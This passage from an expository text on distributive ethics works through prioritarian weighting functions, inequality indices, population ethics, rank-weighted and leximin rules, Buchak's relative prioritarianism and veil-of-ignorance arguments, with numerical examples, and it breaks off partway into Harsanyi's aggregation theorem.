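g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1 − γ) for γ > 0 and γ ≠ 1, and g(w) = ln w for γ = 1.

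The weight on a small gain at level w is w^(−γ), so a gain to someone at half another person's level counts 2^γ times as much. That is about 1.4 times with γ = ½ (the square root), twice with γ = 1 and four times with γ = 2. The comparison depends only on the ratio between the levels, so it is the same for people at 5 and 10 as for people at 50 and 100. Multiplying everyone's level by the same positive number therefore never changes the ranking of outcomes.

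The *Kolm–Pollak* functions, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, are

g(w) = −e^(−βw) for β > 0.

Here the relative weight of two people's gains depends on the difference between their levels. A small gain to someone d units lower counts e^(βd) times as much as the same gain to the other person. With β = 0.1 and a difference of 10 units, it counts about 2.7 times as much, whether the two people are at 0 and 10 or at 90 and 100. Adding the same amount to everyone's level in every outcome never changes how the outcomes are ranked.

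An Atkinson ranking can change when we add a constant to every level, so it makes sense only if the scale's zero is not arbitrary. Take Nagel's two children with γ = 1. Adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying levels, so the city scores 20 × 10 = 200 and the suburb 25 × 9 = 225. If we put zero 8 units higher, the levels become (12, 2) in the city and (17, 1) in the suburb, and the products are 24 and 17. The ranking now favours the city, although nobody's gains or losses have changed. The plain sum favours the suburb by 4 wherever zero is.

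Changing the size of the unit can change the ranking a Kolm–Pollak function gives, but adjusting β corrects this. If we double all the numbers, halving β restores the original ranking. Moving the zero is a more serious problem for the functions that use γ, because no change in γ restores the ranking.

A natural choice for zero is a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living, but some lives may fall below that level, where the square root and the logarithm are undefined. Blackorby and colleagues consider a function that uses w^r for levels of zero and above and −β|w|^r for levels below zero, where r and β are positive (this β is unrelated to the Kolm–Pollak parameter). With r = ½, this function favours the better off among people below zero. A rise from −1 to 0 adds β to the score, and so does a rise from −9 to −4, although the second rise is five times as large and goes to someone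 much worse off. With r above 1, the same problem occurs among people above zero. The only versions that never favour the better off have r = 1 and β of at least 1. They multiply levels below zero by β, so they give no priority among people on the same side of zero. A Kolm–Pollak function avoids the problem because it is concave at every level.

### Nagel's choice, worked out

The city scores higher than the suburb exactly when the second child's rise from 9 to 10 adds more to the sum than the first child's rise from 20 to 25. The numbers below are comparable only within a row, because each function has its own units.

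| Weighting | Second child, 9 to 10 | First child, 20 to 25 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | 1 | 5 | Suburb |
| Square root | 0.162 | 0.528 | Suburb |
| Logarithm (γ = 1) | 0.105 | 0.223 | Suburb |
| γ = 1.8 | 0.0174 | 0.0186 | Suburb |
| γ = 1.9 | 0.0139 | 0.0136 | City |
| γ = 2 | 0.0111 | 0.0100 | City |

A prioritarian can therefore move to the suburb. The city is the better choice only if the second child's single unit counts for more than five times the average of the first child's five units, which in the Atkinson family takes a γ of nearly 1.9. At that value, a small gain to someone at half another person's level counts about 3.7 times as much as the same gain to the other person. Anyone who adopts this γ because of Nagel's case must accept the same ratio wherever one person is at half another's level, for instance at 40 and 80. In the Kolm–Pollak family the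 switch comes between β = 0.12 and β = 0.13, which implies different commitments in other cases. Nagel's case alone is not enough to determine which family or parameter to use.

Nagel's third child is harder to accommodate. If this child's levels match the first child's, the gain from 20 to 25 enters the sum twice, and the city comes out ahead only if γ exceeds a threshold between 2.6 and 2.7. A parent with γ = 2 would move to the city with two children and to the suburb with three. Whatever value of γ we choose, enough healthy siblings will reverse the decision, and a steeper g only raises the number needed. In one sense the formula is consistent with Nagel's claim that the second child's need is as urgent as before, since that child's term has not changed. But the formula also adds up the healthy children's gains, however small each is beside what the badly-off child has at stake.

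### The equally distributed equivalent

Raw scores such as −0.15 mean little by themselves. A more readable number is the *equally distributed equivalent*, the level which, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. Call it E. If everyone were at E the score would be N·g(E), so

E = g⁻¹( [g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)] / N ),

where g⁻¹ undoes g. Suppose two people are at 80 and 20. Their square roots are about 8.94 and 4.47, which average 6.71, and squaring that gives 45. The distribution is worth as much as 45 each, although the mean is 50. A prioritarian with this g would give up as much as 5 units per person to have everyone at the same level.

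Giving more priority to the worse off lowers the equivalent. It is 40 with the logarithm and 32 with γ = 2, and it falls towards 20, the level of the worse-off person, as γ grows without limit.

The equivalent exists for many rankings that are not additive. Blackorby and colleagues show that it exists given only continuity and a weak Pareto condition. An equal distribution with everyone at the lowest level in the actual distribution is no better than the actual one, and an equal distribution with everyone at the highest level is no worse. Continuity guarantees a level between these at which the equal and actual distributions are equally good, and the Pareto condition ensures that there is only one. Ranking outcomes by this level reproduces the original ranking.

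We can also use it to measure inequality. The *Atkinson index* is the proportion of the mean that inequality wastes:

A = 1 − E/μ, where μ is the mean.

For the levels 80 and 20 with the square root it is 1 − 45/50 = 0.1, and with γ = 2 it is 0.36. Writing out E for the Atkinson functions with γ ≠ 1 gives

A = 1 − ( [(w₁/μ)^(1−γ) + … + (w_N/μ)^(1−γ)] / N )^(1/(1−γ)).

The index depends only on the ratio of each person's level to the mean, so it stays the same if everyone's well-being doubles. For a Kolm–Pollak function, the natural measure is the difference μ − E. With β = 0.05, the levels 80 and 20 have an equivalent of about 32.9, which is 17.1 below the mean. This shortfall stays the same if both people gain 10.

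How unequal (80, 20) is on this index depends on γ, which represents how much priority we give to the worse off. The index therefore already includes a moral judgment about the distribution it describes.

### Priority rewritten as a concern for equality

The definition of the index can be turned round. Since E = μ(1 − A), ranking outcomes by the prioritarian sum is the same as ranking them by the mean, reduced in proportion to inequality. It takes one more step to get a subtraction. Multiply E by the number of people and write

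N·E = total − I, where I = N(μ − E).

The term I behaves like a measure of inequality. It is zero when everyone is equally well off and positive otherwise. A Pigou–Dalton transfer lowers it by raising E without changing the total. For levels of 80 and 20 and the square-root function, I is 10, so the score is 100 − 10 = 90.

This is an instance of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Decomposition Theorem. If a ranking depends only on well-being and meets the Pareto conditions, anonymity, Pigou–Dalton and continuity, it orders outcomes by total well-being − I, for some measure of inequality I. In Nagel's case with γ = 2, the city scores 30 − 3.33 = 26.67 and the suburb 34 − 7.53 = 26.47. A pluralist egalitarian could therefore justify the move to the city on the grounds that the suburb offers 4 more units of well-being but also about 4.2 more units of inequality. A prioritarian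 would reach the same decision without mentioning inequality.

The theorem does not imply that every "total minus inequality" formula is prioritarian. Enflo (2022), in *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, gives an example in which inequality, I, is the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people. The list (3, 2, 1) has a total of 6 and gaps that add up to 4, so it scores 2. If the best-off person rises to 4, the total is 7 and the gaps add up to 6, so the score falls to 1 although nobody has lost anything, which violates the Pareto principle.

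If the same ranking can come from either concern, it is unclear what remains of Parfit's contrast. Jensen (2003), in *What is the difference between (moderate) egalitarianism and prioritarianism?*, observes that egalitarians are usually defined as people who give some weight to an inequality ordering, and that this definition fails to separate egalitarian rankings from prioritarian ones. Jensen proposes to define egalitarians instead as people who value a benefit more the worse off its recipient is *relative to others*, and whose ranking is not additively separable. This makes the two views different by definition, but it does not imply the levelling-down objection.

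Broome draws the same distinction and shows that there are pairs of alternatives of which any egalitarian must think the first better and any prioritarian must think the two equally good. One such pair involves a coin toss. In the first prospect, two people are both at 80 if the coin lands heads and both at 20 if it lands tails. In the second, one of them is at 80 and the other at 20 whichever way it lands. The expected value of the prioritarian sum is g(80) + g(20) for both prospects, whatever g is. But someone who cares about the gap between the two people will prefer the first prospect, because it leaves them equal however the coin lands.

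This disagreement remains because the decomposition preserves only the order of outcomes. If we take expectations of N·E instead of the sum, still with the square root as g, the first prospect scores ½ × 160 + ½ × 40 = 100 and the second scores 90. So a person's ranking of risky prospects can reveal whether they care about equality or priority, even though their ranking of outcomes without risk may not.

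On the other side, Fleurbaey (2015), in *Equality versus Priority: How Relevant Is the Distinction?*, distinguishes a ranking from the reasons for it and argues that one can favor both equality and separability. Someone might think that inequality is bad in itself and also that how well off unaffected people are should not influence a choice. This person would rank certain outcomes exactly as a prioritarian does, but for an egalitarian reason. Jensen's definition would not count this person as an egalitarian, and it seems odd to settle that by definition.

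Enflo goes further and holds that egalitarianism and prioritarianism can always share a measure. The argument relies on two minimal conditions. An egalitarian must think that if two populations have the same total and differ only in one pair of people, the one with the smaller gap in that pair is better. A prioritarian must think that if either of two people could be raised by the same amount, it is better to raise the worse off. For example, adding one unit to (5, 3) gives either (5, 4) or (6, 3). Under the prioritarian condition, (5, 4) is better because the unit went to the person at 3. Under the egalitarian condition, (5, 4) is also better because both totals are 9 and its gap is 1 instead of 3. Enflo proves that the conditions are equivalent and argues that each is all that its theory requires of a measure.

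The equivalence is sound, but the second claim is harder to accept. Both conditions are versions of Pigou–Dalton, and neither requires separability. To treat them as sufficient, Enflo has to count rank-weighted sums as prioritarian because they favour people who are worse off than others in the same population. Parfit meant his comparison with altitude to exclude that kind of dependence on other people. If we keep Parfit's meaning, the rankings of outcomes available to a prioritarian are only some of those available to an egalitarian.

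Hausman (2015), in *Equality versus Priority: A Misleading Distinction*, thinks the choice between equality and priority is misconceived. Hausman argues that we should ask why inequalities in well-being matter apart from their effects, and answers that reducing them serves a commitment to people's equal moral status. Depending on the circumstances and on what there is to distribute, someone with that commitment may choose as a prioritarian would. A formula that fits their choices would then be a poor guide to what they care about.

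### When the number of people varies

So far every outcome has contained the same people, so adding a constant k to g raises every score by N·k and doesn't change the ranking. When N differs between outcomes, k matters because it determines whether an extra life raises or lowers the score.

Blackorby and colleagues show that, given anonymity, continuity and the weak Pareto condition, the value of an outcome can depend only on how many people it contains and on their equally distributed equivalent. The main prioritarian proposals combine these two quantities in different ways.

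| Version | Score | In terms of N and E |
|---|---|---|
| Total | g(w₁) + … + g(w_N), with g(0) = 0 | N·g(E) |
| Average | [g(w₁) + … + g(w_N)] / N | g(E) |
| Critical-level | [g(w₁) − g(l)] + … + [g(w_N) − g(l)] | N·[g(E) − g(l)] |

Zero is the level of a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, and l is a *critical level* that a new life must exceed to make the outcome better. To see what the proposals imply, take the Kolm–Pollak function with β = 0.02 and add 1 so that g(0) = 0. This gives g(w) = 1 − e^(−0.02w). (An Atkinson function with γ of 1 or more has no finite value at zero, so the γ that favoured Nagel's city could not be used in the total version at all.)

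The total version implies what Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*, that for any population of ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Total utilitarianism has the same implication. If ten billion people are at level 100, total utilitarianism requires more than a trillion people at level 1 to outweigh them. With the prioritarian function above, about 437 billion are enough. This larger population is better despite containing less than half as much well-being, because almost all of its well-being falls at low levels, where each unit counts for more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holtug calls this the *Super-repugnant Conclusion*. It follows directly from the concavity that made the formula attractive for a fixed population.

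Concavity makes the sum more plausible for bad lives. Total utilitarians must say that ten billion people at −100 are better than slightly more than a trillion people at −1, whose lives are just below the level worth living. With our function, the second outcome is worse only if it contains more than about 3.2 trillion people. The total version also supports a moderate form of the common intuition that we have strong reason not to create miserable people and little or no reason to create happy ones. Adding a life at −100 lowers the score by about 6.4, while adding a life at 100 raises it by about 0.9. If happy lives had no value at all, it seems that it would be better if everyone stopped having children, because a few of those children will be miserable and nothing could make up for that. The moderate form avoids this implication because it allows happy lives to make up for miserable ones.

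The average version avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since a population at level 1 always has a lower average than a population at 100. But it can count adding a miserable person as an improvement, because if everyone is at −50, a new person at −40 raises the average. Adding a person improves the outcome whenever their well-being is above the equally distributed equivalent of the people who already exist, so the value of having a child depends on how everyone else has lived. Parfit objected to averaging well-being because it makes research on the ancient Egyptians relevant to whether we should have children, and averaging g(w) has the same problem.

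If we extend separability to comparisons between populations of different sizes, the average version is ruled out and the critical-level version remains. Blackorby and colleagues need only one further assumption, that there is at least one population to which we could add a person, at some level l, without making things better or worse. Suppose that adding someone at l to population P makes no difference. By separability, it still makes no difference when the people of some other population Q are also present. The people of P are unaffected, so we can remove them, and adding someone at l to Q alone makes no difference either. The critical level must therefore be the same for every population.

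When l is zero, this is the total version again. Blackorby and colleagues recommend a positive l because it prevents the Repugnant Conclusion. If l is 10, each life at level 1 contributes about −0.16 in our example, so no number of such lives can outweigh a population at 100. But adding lives between 0 and 10 then counts as making the world worse, even though those lives are worth living for the people who live them. Adding 41 people at level 1 even lowers the score by more than adding one person with a terrible life at −100.

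Parfit responded by restricting the Priority View. In 2012 he wrote that it cannot be applied when different people would exist in the different outcomes, and that such cases call for other principles. This protects the view from the Super-repugnant Conclusion, but it leaves prioritarians without an answer about any policy that affects who is born. Such policies include climate policy and, over a long enough period, most large public decisions.

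## Scores that are not additive across people

Anyone who rejects the prioritarian sum for a fixed population must give up at least one of the conditions that imply it. In the table, v₁ is the level of the worst-off person in an outcome, v₂ the level of the next worst off, and v_N the level of the best off. Each subscript marks a position in the order, whoever occupies it.

| Rule | How it scores or compares outcomes | One real number per outcome? | What it gives up |
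|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality penalty | total − I | Yes | Separability, for most choices of I |
| Rank-weighted sum | k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + … + k_Nv_N, with k₁ > k₂ > … > k_N > 0 | Yes | Separability |
| Maximin | v₁ | Yes | Pareto, Pigou–Dalton and separability |
| Leximin | v₁ first, then v₂, and so on | No | Continuity |
| Sufficiency threshold | Well-being up to a threshold first, then well-being above it | No | Continuity, and Pigou–Dalton above the threshold |
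| Nash product | w₁ × w₂ × … × w_N | Yes | Nothing, if every level is positive |

### Inequality penalties and rank weights

The most direct way to write down pluralist egalitarianism is to subtract a penalty for inequality from the total. A suitable penalty reproduces a prioritarian ranking, including its separability. Other penalties, such as Enflo's sum of all the gaps between people, violate the Pareto principle.

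Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe a penalty that avoids this. They start from the *mean absolute difference*, MD, which is the average gap between two people picked at random (possibly the same person twice). The score is

total − α·N·MD, with α between 0 and ½.

If α is ½ or more, the score can violate the Pareto principle. With three people, N·MD is two-thirds of the sum of the three gaps, so an α of ⅜ subtracts a quarter of that sum. Enflo's list (3, 2, 1) then scores 6 − 1 = 5. If the best-off person rises to 4, the score rises to 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, as the Pareto principle requires.

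For three people, this particular penalty gives a rank-weighted sum, even though such a sum contains no measure of inequality. The gaps are v₂ − v₁, v₃ − v₂ and v₃ − v₁, which add up to 2v₃ − 2v₁. Subtracting a quarter of that from the total leaves 1.5v₁ + v₂ + 0.5v₃, which is half of 3v₁ + 2v₂ + v₃. So weights of 3, 2 and 1 give the same ranking as the penalty.

Rank weights do not depend on how far apart people are. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a small gain to the worst-off person counts three times as much as the same gain to the best-off person, whether the gap between them is 1 or 1,000. A prioritarian function would give nearly equal weight to gains for two people who are almost equally well off. In Nagel's two-child case, a rank-weighted sum is higher for the city only if the lower position has more than five times the weight of the upper one.

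### Maximin, leximin and thresholds

*Maximin* scores an outcome by its lowest level. It scores (9, 20) and (9, 25) equally, so it violates the Pareto principle. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest levels.

Under leximin, we can no longer give each outcome a real number that reflects its rank. Suppose we could do so for two people. For each level a, leximin ranks (a, a + 2) above (a, a + 1), so there would be an interval between their numbers. For a higher a, the whole interval would lie further up, because the worst-off person is better off. The intervals would therefore not overlap, and since every interval contains a fraction, each a would have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such numbering exists. Without numbers there is no expected value to calculate, and an algorithm that maximises a single number cannot follow leximin exactly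 over a continuous range of levels.

Leximin favours moving Nagel's family to the city, because 10 is more than 9, however many healthy siblings there are. That fits Nagel's feeling about the third child better than any prioritarian sum does. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case in which ignoring the number of people is hard to defend. Everyone in a group has a serious chronic illness, and one member, Darsh, also gets tension headaches. A pill can either stop Darsh's headaches from becoming slightly worse or cure everyone else. Leximin favours treating the headaches, even if the group contains thousands of people.

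A rule can violate continuity and still allow enough benefits to better-off people to outweigh a loss to someone worse off. The same encyclopedia entry describes one that compares sums of g(w) and breaks ties by comparing sums of another concave function of well-being.

*Sufficientism* gives absolute priority to people who do not have enough. To state it exactly, choose a threshold T and compute two sums for each outcome:

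primary score = g(min(w₁, T)) + … + g(min(w_N, T))

secondary score = max(w₁, T) + … + max(w_N, T).

The secondary score matters only when the primary scores are equal. If T is 10, (5, 12) is better than (4, 30), because the first person gains 1 below the threshold and the second person's loss of 18 is entirely above it. Above the threshold the rule is utilitarian, so it ranks (12, 30) and (16, 26) as equally good, although a Pigou–Dalton transfer turns the first into the second. A variant called *prioritarianism with a lexical threshold* applies g in the secondary score too, and so ranks (16, 26) higher.

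Both scores are sums with one term per person, so threshold views are separable. But they have no rate of exchange between well-being below the threshold and well-being above it. If T marks the point at which a person's basic needs are met, the smallest loss to someone just below T outweighs any gains to any number of people just above it. A milder view could use one weighting function that is steep below T and shallow above it, which would make the score continuous and fully additive. Tarsney and Thomas count sufficiency views as a special case of prioritarianism, since their definition requires the function to be concave but not strictly concave.

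### Why the Nash product is no exception

Multiplying levels looks like a clear alternative to adding them. In the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, an extra unit for one person raises the score by the product of everyone else's levels, so each person's contribution seems to depend on all the others. But the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

ln(w₁ × w₂ × … × w_N) = ln w₁ + ln w₂ + … + ln w_N.

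The logarithm is increasing, so both sides rank outcomes in the same order. The right-hand side is the prioritarian sum with γ = 1. If an unaffected person is at level c, both products include the factor c, so it doesn't affect which is larger. The product works only for positive levels. If one person is at zero, the product is zero however well everyone else is doing, and two negative levels multiply to a positive number.

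The product of people's levels and the sum of the logarithms of those levels rank outcomes the same way, but they can rank gambles differently. In the risky version of the move to the city, the first child is at 20 and the second reaches either 14 or 6. The products are 280 and 120, which average 200, the same as if the second child were certain to reach 10. If we average the sums of logarithms instead, the gamble is only as good as a certain level of about 9.2 for the second child.

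### An unaffected person reverses the ranking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example with three people to show what giving up separability involves. In each pair below, Able gains 4, Baker loses 10, and Rick is unaffected.

| Outcome | Able | Baker | Rick | 3v₁ + 2v₂ + v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50 | 100 | 70 | 390 |
| y | 54 | 90 | 70 | 392 |
| x* | 50 | 100 | 10 | 230 |
| y* | 54 | 90 | 10 | 228 |

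When Rick is at 70, Able is the worst off and has a weight of 3. Able's gain adds 12 and Baker's loss subtracts 10, so y is better. When Rick is at 10, Able is in the middle and has a weight of 2. Able's gain then adds 8, so x* is better.

The equivalent inequality penalty, a quarter of the sum of the gaps, gives an egalitarian explanation. Moving from x to y lowers the total by 6 but lowers the penalty by 7, from 25 to 18. With Rick at 10, Able's gain widens the gap between Able and Rick, so the penalty falls by only 5, too little to offset the loss of 6 in the total.

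Prioritarians can disagree about whether Able's gain outweighs Baker's loss, because x is better under the logarithm but y is better under γ = 2. Rick's level makes no difference, whichever function they choose.

Parfit's remark about research into ancient Egypt was aimed at average utilitarianism, but it also gives a reason to doubt that Rick should matter. Suppose Rick was an ancient Egyptian and Able and Baker are alive today. If archaeologists disagreed about whether Rick lived at 70 or at 10, we would have to wait for their findings before deciding whether to help Able. The same problem would arise if Rick lived on Mars.

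Separability also makes decisions manageable, because we can ignore everyone a choice is sure not to affect. This is a good reason to use a separable score but a weaker reason to think that it gives the true ranking, since a correct theory might be hard to apply.

Adler's framework of claims across outcomes gives another argument for separability. Suppose Jia has a claim to one of two outcomes. To reject separability, we must let the strength of that claim depend on how Jia compares with people who have nothing at stake, as well as on Jia's level of well-being and possible gain. Adler finds it hard to see why that comparison should matter. If other people's wealth makes Jia envious or powerless, Jia's level of well-being already reflects that, and counting it again would be a mistake.

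Temkin would answer that the unfairness of undeserved inequality need not be reflected in anyone's level of well-being. A case like Temkin's asteroid example, with invented figures, shows how unaffected people could then matter. Asteroid debris will hit either a person at 60, who would lose ten units of well-being, or a person at 50, who would lose nine. If everyone else is at 50, letting it hit the better-off person leaves everyone equal, though the total loss is one unit greater. If everyone else's levels already vary widely, the same choice does not produce equality. Someone who cares about equality for its own sake can reasonably choose differently in these two situations.

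Ordinary sympathy seems to be comparative too. Buchak (2022), in *Relative priority*, reports Temkin's point that a typical poor person in the United States is very well off by historical standards. We are moved by how that person fares relative to others in the same society. A prioritarian could reply that being poor in a rich society harms a person in ways that historical comparisons of income miss. The example supports Temkin only if our concern remains after we have counted those harms.

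### Relative priority

The philosopher Buchak rejects separability without holding that inequality is bad in itself. On this view, *relative prioritarianism*, only well-being has value, but the well-being of people who are relatively worse off counts for more in the overall good.

Buchak compares a society to a chain to explain how position can matter without being valuable. If a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, its strength depends on how the links compare. But no link becomes weaker because another is stronger, and nobody thinks variation between the links is a further defect. Similarly, Able's gain is worth 4 to Able whatever Rick's level is, and that level affects only how much those 4 units count towards the overall good. Relative prioritarians therefore escape the levelling-down objection as other prioritarians do, because they see nothing good in a loss.

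Buchak uses this distinction to criticise prioritarianism in its usual form. Suppose Ann is the only person in the world. By definition, she has equally strong reasons to want to rise from 100 to 200 and from 200 to 300. A prioritarian stranger who cares only about what is good for Ann would still have a stronger reason to help with the first rise. Buchak finds this odd, and a rank-weighted sum avoids it because Ann's rank cannot change when she is alone. But many people think it is more urgent to relieve severe hunger than to improve a comfortable life, even for the same person. Buchak replies that they underestimate how much more well-being a daily sandwich brings a hungry person. To give someone who has enough to eat the same benefit, we might have to cure an illness and drastically raise their pay.

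Buchak also objects that prioritarianism, unlike a rank-weighted sum, needs a meaningful zero of well-being. The Atkinson functions do need one, but the Kolm–Pollak functions do not.

Buchak mentions a *hybrid* view for people who find both kinds of priority attractive: k₁g(v₁) + k₂g(v₂) + … + k_Ng(v_N). This view also violates separability.

### The veil of ignorance

Calling society a chain does not show that its worst-off members should have more weight. Buchak argues for that conclusion by adapting an older argument, the *veil of ignorance*, in which people choose between societies without knowing who they will be. Suppose that Policy X produces the distribution below, while Policy Y puts everyone at 4. The last two columns show how much weight each group gets under two ways of choosing.

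| Share of people under Policy X | Level | Weight with expected value | Weight with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 29% | 6 | 0.29 | 0.0899 |
| 1% | 7 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| **Score** | | **4.01** | **3.10** |

The economist John Harsanyi assumed that each chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, knows how good each life is for the person living it, and maximises expected utility. Choosing Policy X then amounts to accepting a lottery with a 20% chance of a life at level 1, a 50% chance of a life at level 4, and so on. The lottery's expected utility is 4.01, which is also the average level in that society. Harsanyi's chooser therefore slightly prefers Policy X, and would always prefer the society with the higher average, as a utilitarian would when the population is fixed.

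Rawls denied that people behind the veil could assign such probabilities. He thought they should therefore choose the option with the best worst case, a rule called maximin. They would compare the worst outcomes, 1 and 4, and prefer Policy Y.

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but changes the rule for choosing. We can calculate an expected value by adding up possible improvements. Policy X guarantees 1, offers at least 3 more with probability 0.8, a further 2 with probability 0.3, and a last 1 with probability 0.01. Weighting each improvement by its probability gives

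1 + 3(0.8) + 2(0.3) + 1(0.01) = 4.01.

Buchak replaces each probability p by r(p), where the *risk function* r measures how much a person cares about benefits that come only with probability p. Someone who avoids risk gives less weight to uncertain improvements. If r(p) = p², the score is

1 + 3(0.64) + 2(0.09) + 1(0.0001) ≈ 3.10,

and Policy Y is better. Regrouping the terms by person gives the weights in the last column. The worst-off fifth of the population have a weight of 0.36, which is 1.8 times their share. The result is a rank-weighted sum.

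People have different attitudes to risk, however, and Buchak thinks many of them are rational. To get a single distributive rule, Buchak considers how we take risks on behalf of strangers. In one example, an acquaintance has a shoulder injury that is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain if the muscle is pulled. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly ease a pulled muscle. You might risk using heat on your own shoulder, but it seems you should give your acquaintance ice. Buchak concludes that when we do not know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If everyone behind the veil chooses on that assumption, they will agree on how much extra weight the worse off should get.

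Buchak's justification, like Adler's, rests on comparisons across outcomes. Buchak argues that we owe people an explanation for their *disappointments*, the differences between what they have and what they could have had under another arrangement. But Buchak adds that we owe a stronger justification to people who are relatively worse off. This makes the strength of a person's claim depend on how other people fare, a kind of dependence that Adler could see no reason for. So a theory of claims across outcomes supports separability only if a person's rank doesn't affect the strength of their claim.

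The argument depends heavily on its premises about risk, as Buchak accepts. A risk-neutral attitude behind the veil leads back to utilitarianism, and extreme caution leads to maximin. People could also be cautious by maximising the expectation of a concave function of well-being, instead of giving extra weight to the worst possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a veil-of-ignorance argument of this kind for ordinary prioritarianism, which is separable. The veil alone therefore cannot settle whether separability is true.

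Critics have attacked other steps. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, extends the argument to policies whose results are uncertain, and finds that it recommends some choices that every rational person affected would oppose, and others that are guaranteed to produce a worse distribution. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to the assumption of equal chances. If Rawls's question is how a society's basic institutions should distribute rights, income and opportunities, then people behind the veil would need to know how many people each proposed principle would put in each social class. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this for some of the principles, and argues that even if they could, letting them use the information would conflict with moral ideals that should shape the choice of fundamental principles. The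 argument could still apply to narrower questions, where the numbers are available.

### When almost everyone is unaffected

Tarsney and Thomas show that rejecting separability may make less practical difference than the example of Rick suggests. Their argument concerns the *background population*, the people who will exist at the same levels whatever we choose. (Strictly, only the number of people at each level has to stay the same, so it does not matter if our choice changes who those people are.)

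Their results assume that the background population grows while the proportion of people at each level stays fixed. A non-additive ranking *converges* with an additive one if, whenever the additive ranking places one option above another, the non-additive ranking does too once the background population is large enough. How large it must be can depend on the options.

For a ranking with an inequality penalty to converge with an additive score, the inequality measure I must depend smoothly on the proportions of people at each level, and the penalty must either be fixed or grow in proportion to population size. These conditions are also sufficient. If the original ranking also satisfies the Pareto principle and never counts a Pigou–Dalton transfer as making things worse, the weighting function in the additive score is increasing and concave, though perhaps not strictly, so the egalitarian chooses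 as a prioritarian would.

The penalty based on the mean absolute difference shows why. As the background grows, the weighting function approaches

f(w) = w − 2α·d(w) + a constant,

where d(w) is the average distance between w and the levels in the background. The weight on a small gain is 1 − 2α × (share of the background below w − share above w). A person's weight still depends on rank, but when millions of people are in the background, moving one person hardly alters anyone's rank. Rank has become a function of level.

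Suppose we add to the example a million people whose levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100, again with α = ⅜. Able's rise from 50 to 54 adds about 3.88 and Baker's fall from 100 to 90 subtracts about 3.25, so helping Able is better whether Rick is at 70 or at 10. But if the million people were all at 10, Able's rise would add only 1 and Baker's fall would subtract 2.5, so helping Able would be worse. Adding a large population therefore stops Rick's level from affecting which outcome is better, but the levels of the added people as a whole still affect it. Someone persuaded by Parfit's remark about Egypt will still object to that dependence.

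Rank-weighted sums need more care, because there are several ways to extend them to larger populations. If the weights depend on a person's position as a *proportion* of the population, as in the most obvious extension of Buchak's argument, the result for inequality penalties applies. Attaching weights to absolute positions instead, from the worst-off person upwards, can give surprising results:

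- If the weights fall towards some positive floor, the ranking converges with total utilitarianism, at least when nobody affected is below the lowest level in the background. Almost everyone ends up with nearly the same weight, and priority to the worse off disappears.
- If each weight is a fixed fraction β of the one before it, the ranking converges with a version of leximin. Suppose two people are at 99 and many others are at 100. With β = 0.9 and at least 86 people in the background, it would be worse for one of the two to fall to 98 even if the other rose to 1,000.

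As the background population grows, average utilitarianism converges with a critical-level view whose critical level is the background average. This affects decisions about human survival. Suppose the present generation has 10 billion people at an average welfare of 1, and a future population of 10¹⁷ people at an average of 2 will exist only if humanity avoids a catastrophe that has a one-half chance of happening. With no background population, average utilitarians would accept a loss of 0.02 units per person now to reduce that chance by one percentage point. With 10²⁰ background lives averaging zero, they would accept the same loss for a reduction of about one in a billion, as would total utilitarians.

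Real backgrounds do seem to be that large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over the past 500 million years. Even if we count a mouse for less than a human being, by weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the estimate is still about 10¹³, roughly a thousand times the present human population. In the survival example, a background of that size would lead average utilitarians to accept the loss of 0.02 for a reduction of about five in a million.

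Someone who rejects separability could ignore past lives and count only what we can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the idea of making the *world* better, and that two people with the same theory, choosing at different times, could work against each other and produce a result that both think worse. They add that most choices barely change the number of people and animals at each welfare level over the next century, so a large background population would remain even without past lives.

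These replies address theories that rank whole worlds. But many egalitarians care about inequality within a society, and a public body usually scores outcomes only for its own residents. If its decision affects most of them, there is no large unaffected population to make a rank-weighted sum and a prioritarian sum agree, and the choice between them can determine which policy the body adopts.

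## Harsanyi's theorem and the measure of well-being

Rank-weighted sums and prioritarian sums differ on separability, and the arguments for separability so far have relied on judgements about cases such as Rick's. In 1955 Harsanyi published an argument for adding that requires no such judgements. Its premises concern risk, and it is separate from the argument from the veil of ignorance. Mongin and Pivato quote Harsanyi's description of its philosophical assumptions as "almost trivial". If that is right, nearly everyone should score outcomes by adding, and the remaining dispute is about what to add.

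### The premises and the conclusion

Two of the three premises use *expected utility theory*, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formulated it in 1944. A ranking of prospects obeys the theory if it satisfies four axioms. It must be transitive, and it must be complete, so that we can compare any two prospects. It must also be continuous, which here means that if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q. The last axiom is *independence*. For example, if P is better than Q, then a 30% chance of P is better than a 30% chance of Q, provided the other 70% is the same in both cases.

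Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that for any such ranking we can give each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected utility is higher. We can choose the zero and the unit freely, as with temperature scales.

Harsanyi assumes that:

- each person's ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory;
- the overall ranking of prospects obeys it too;
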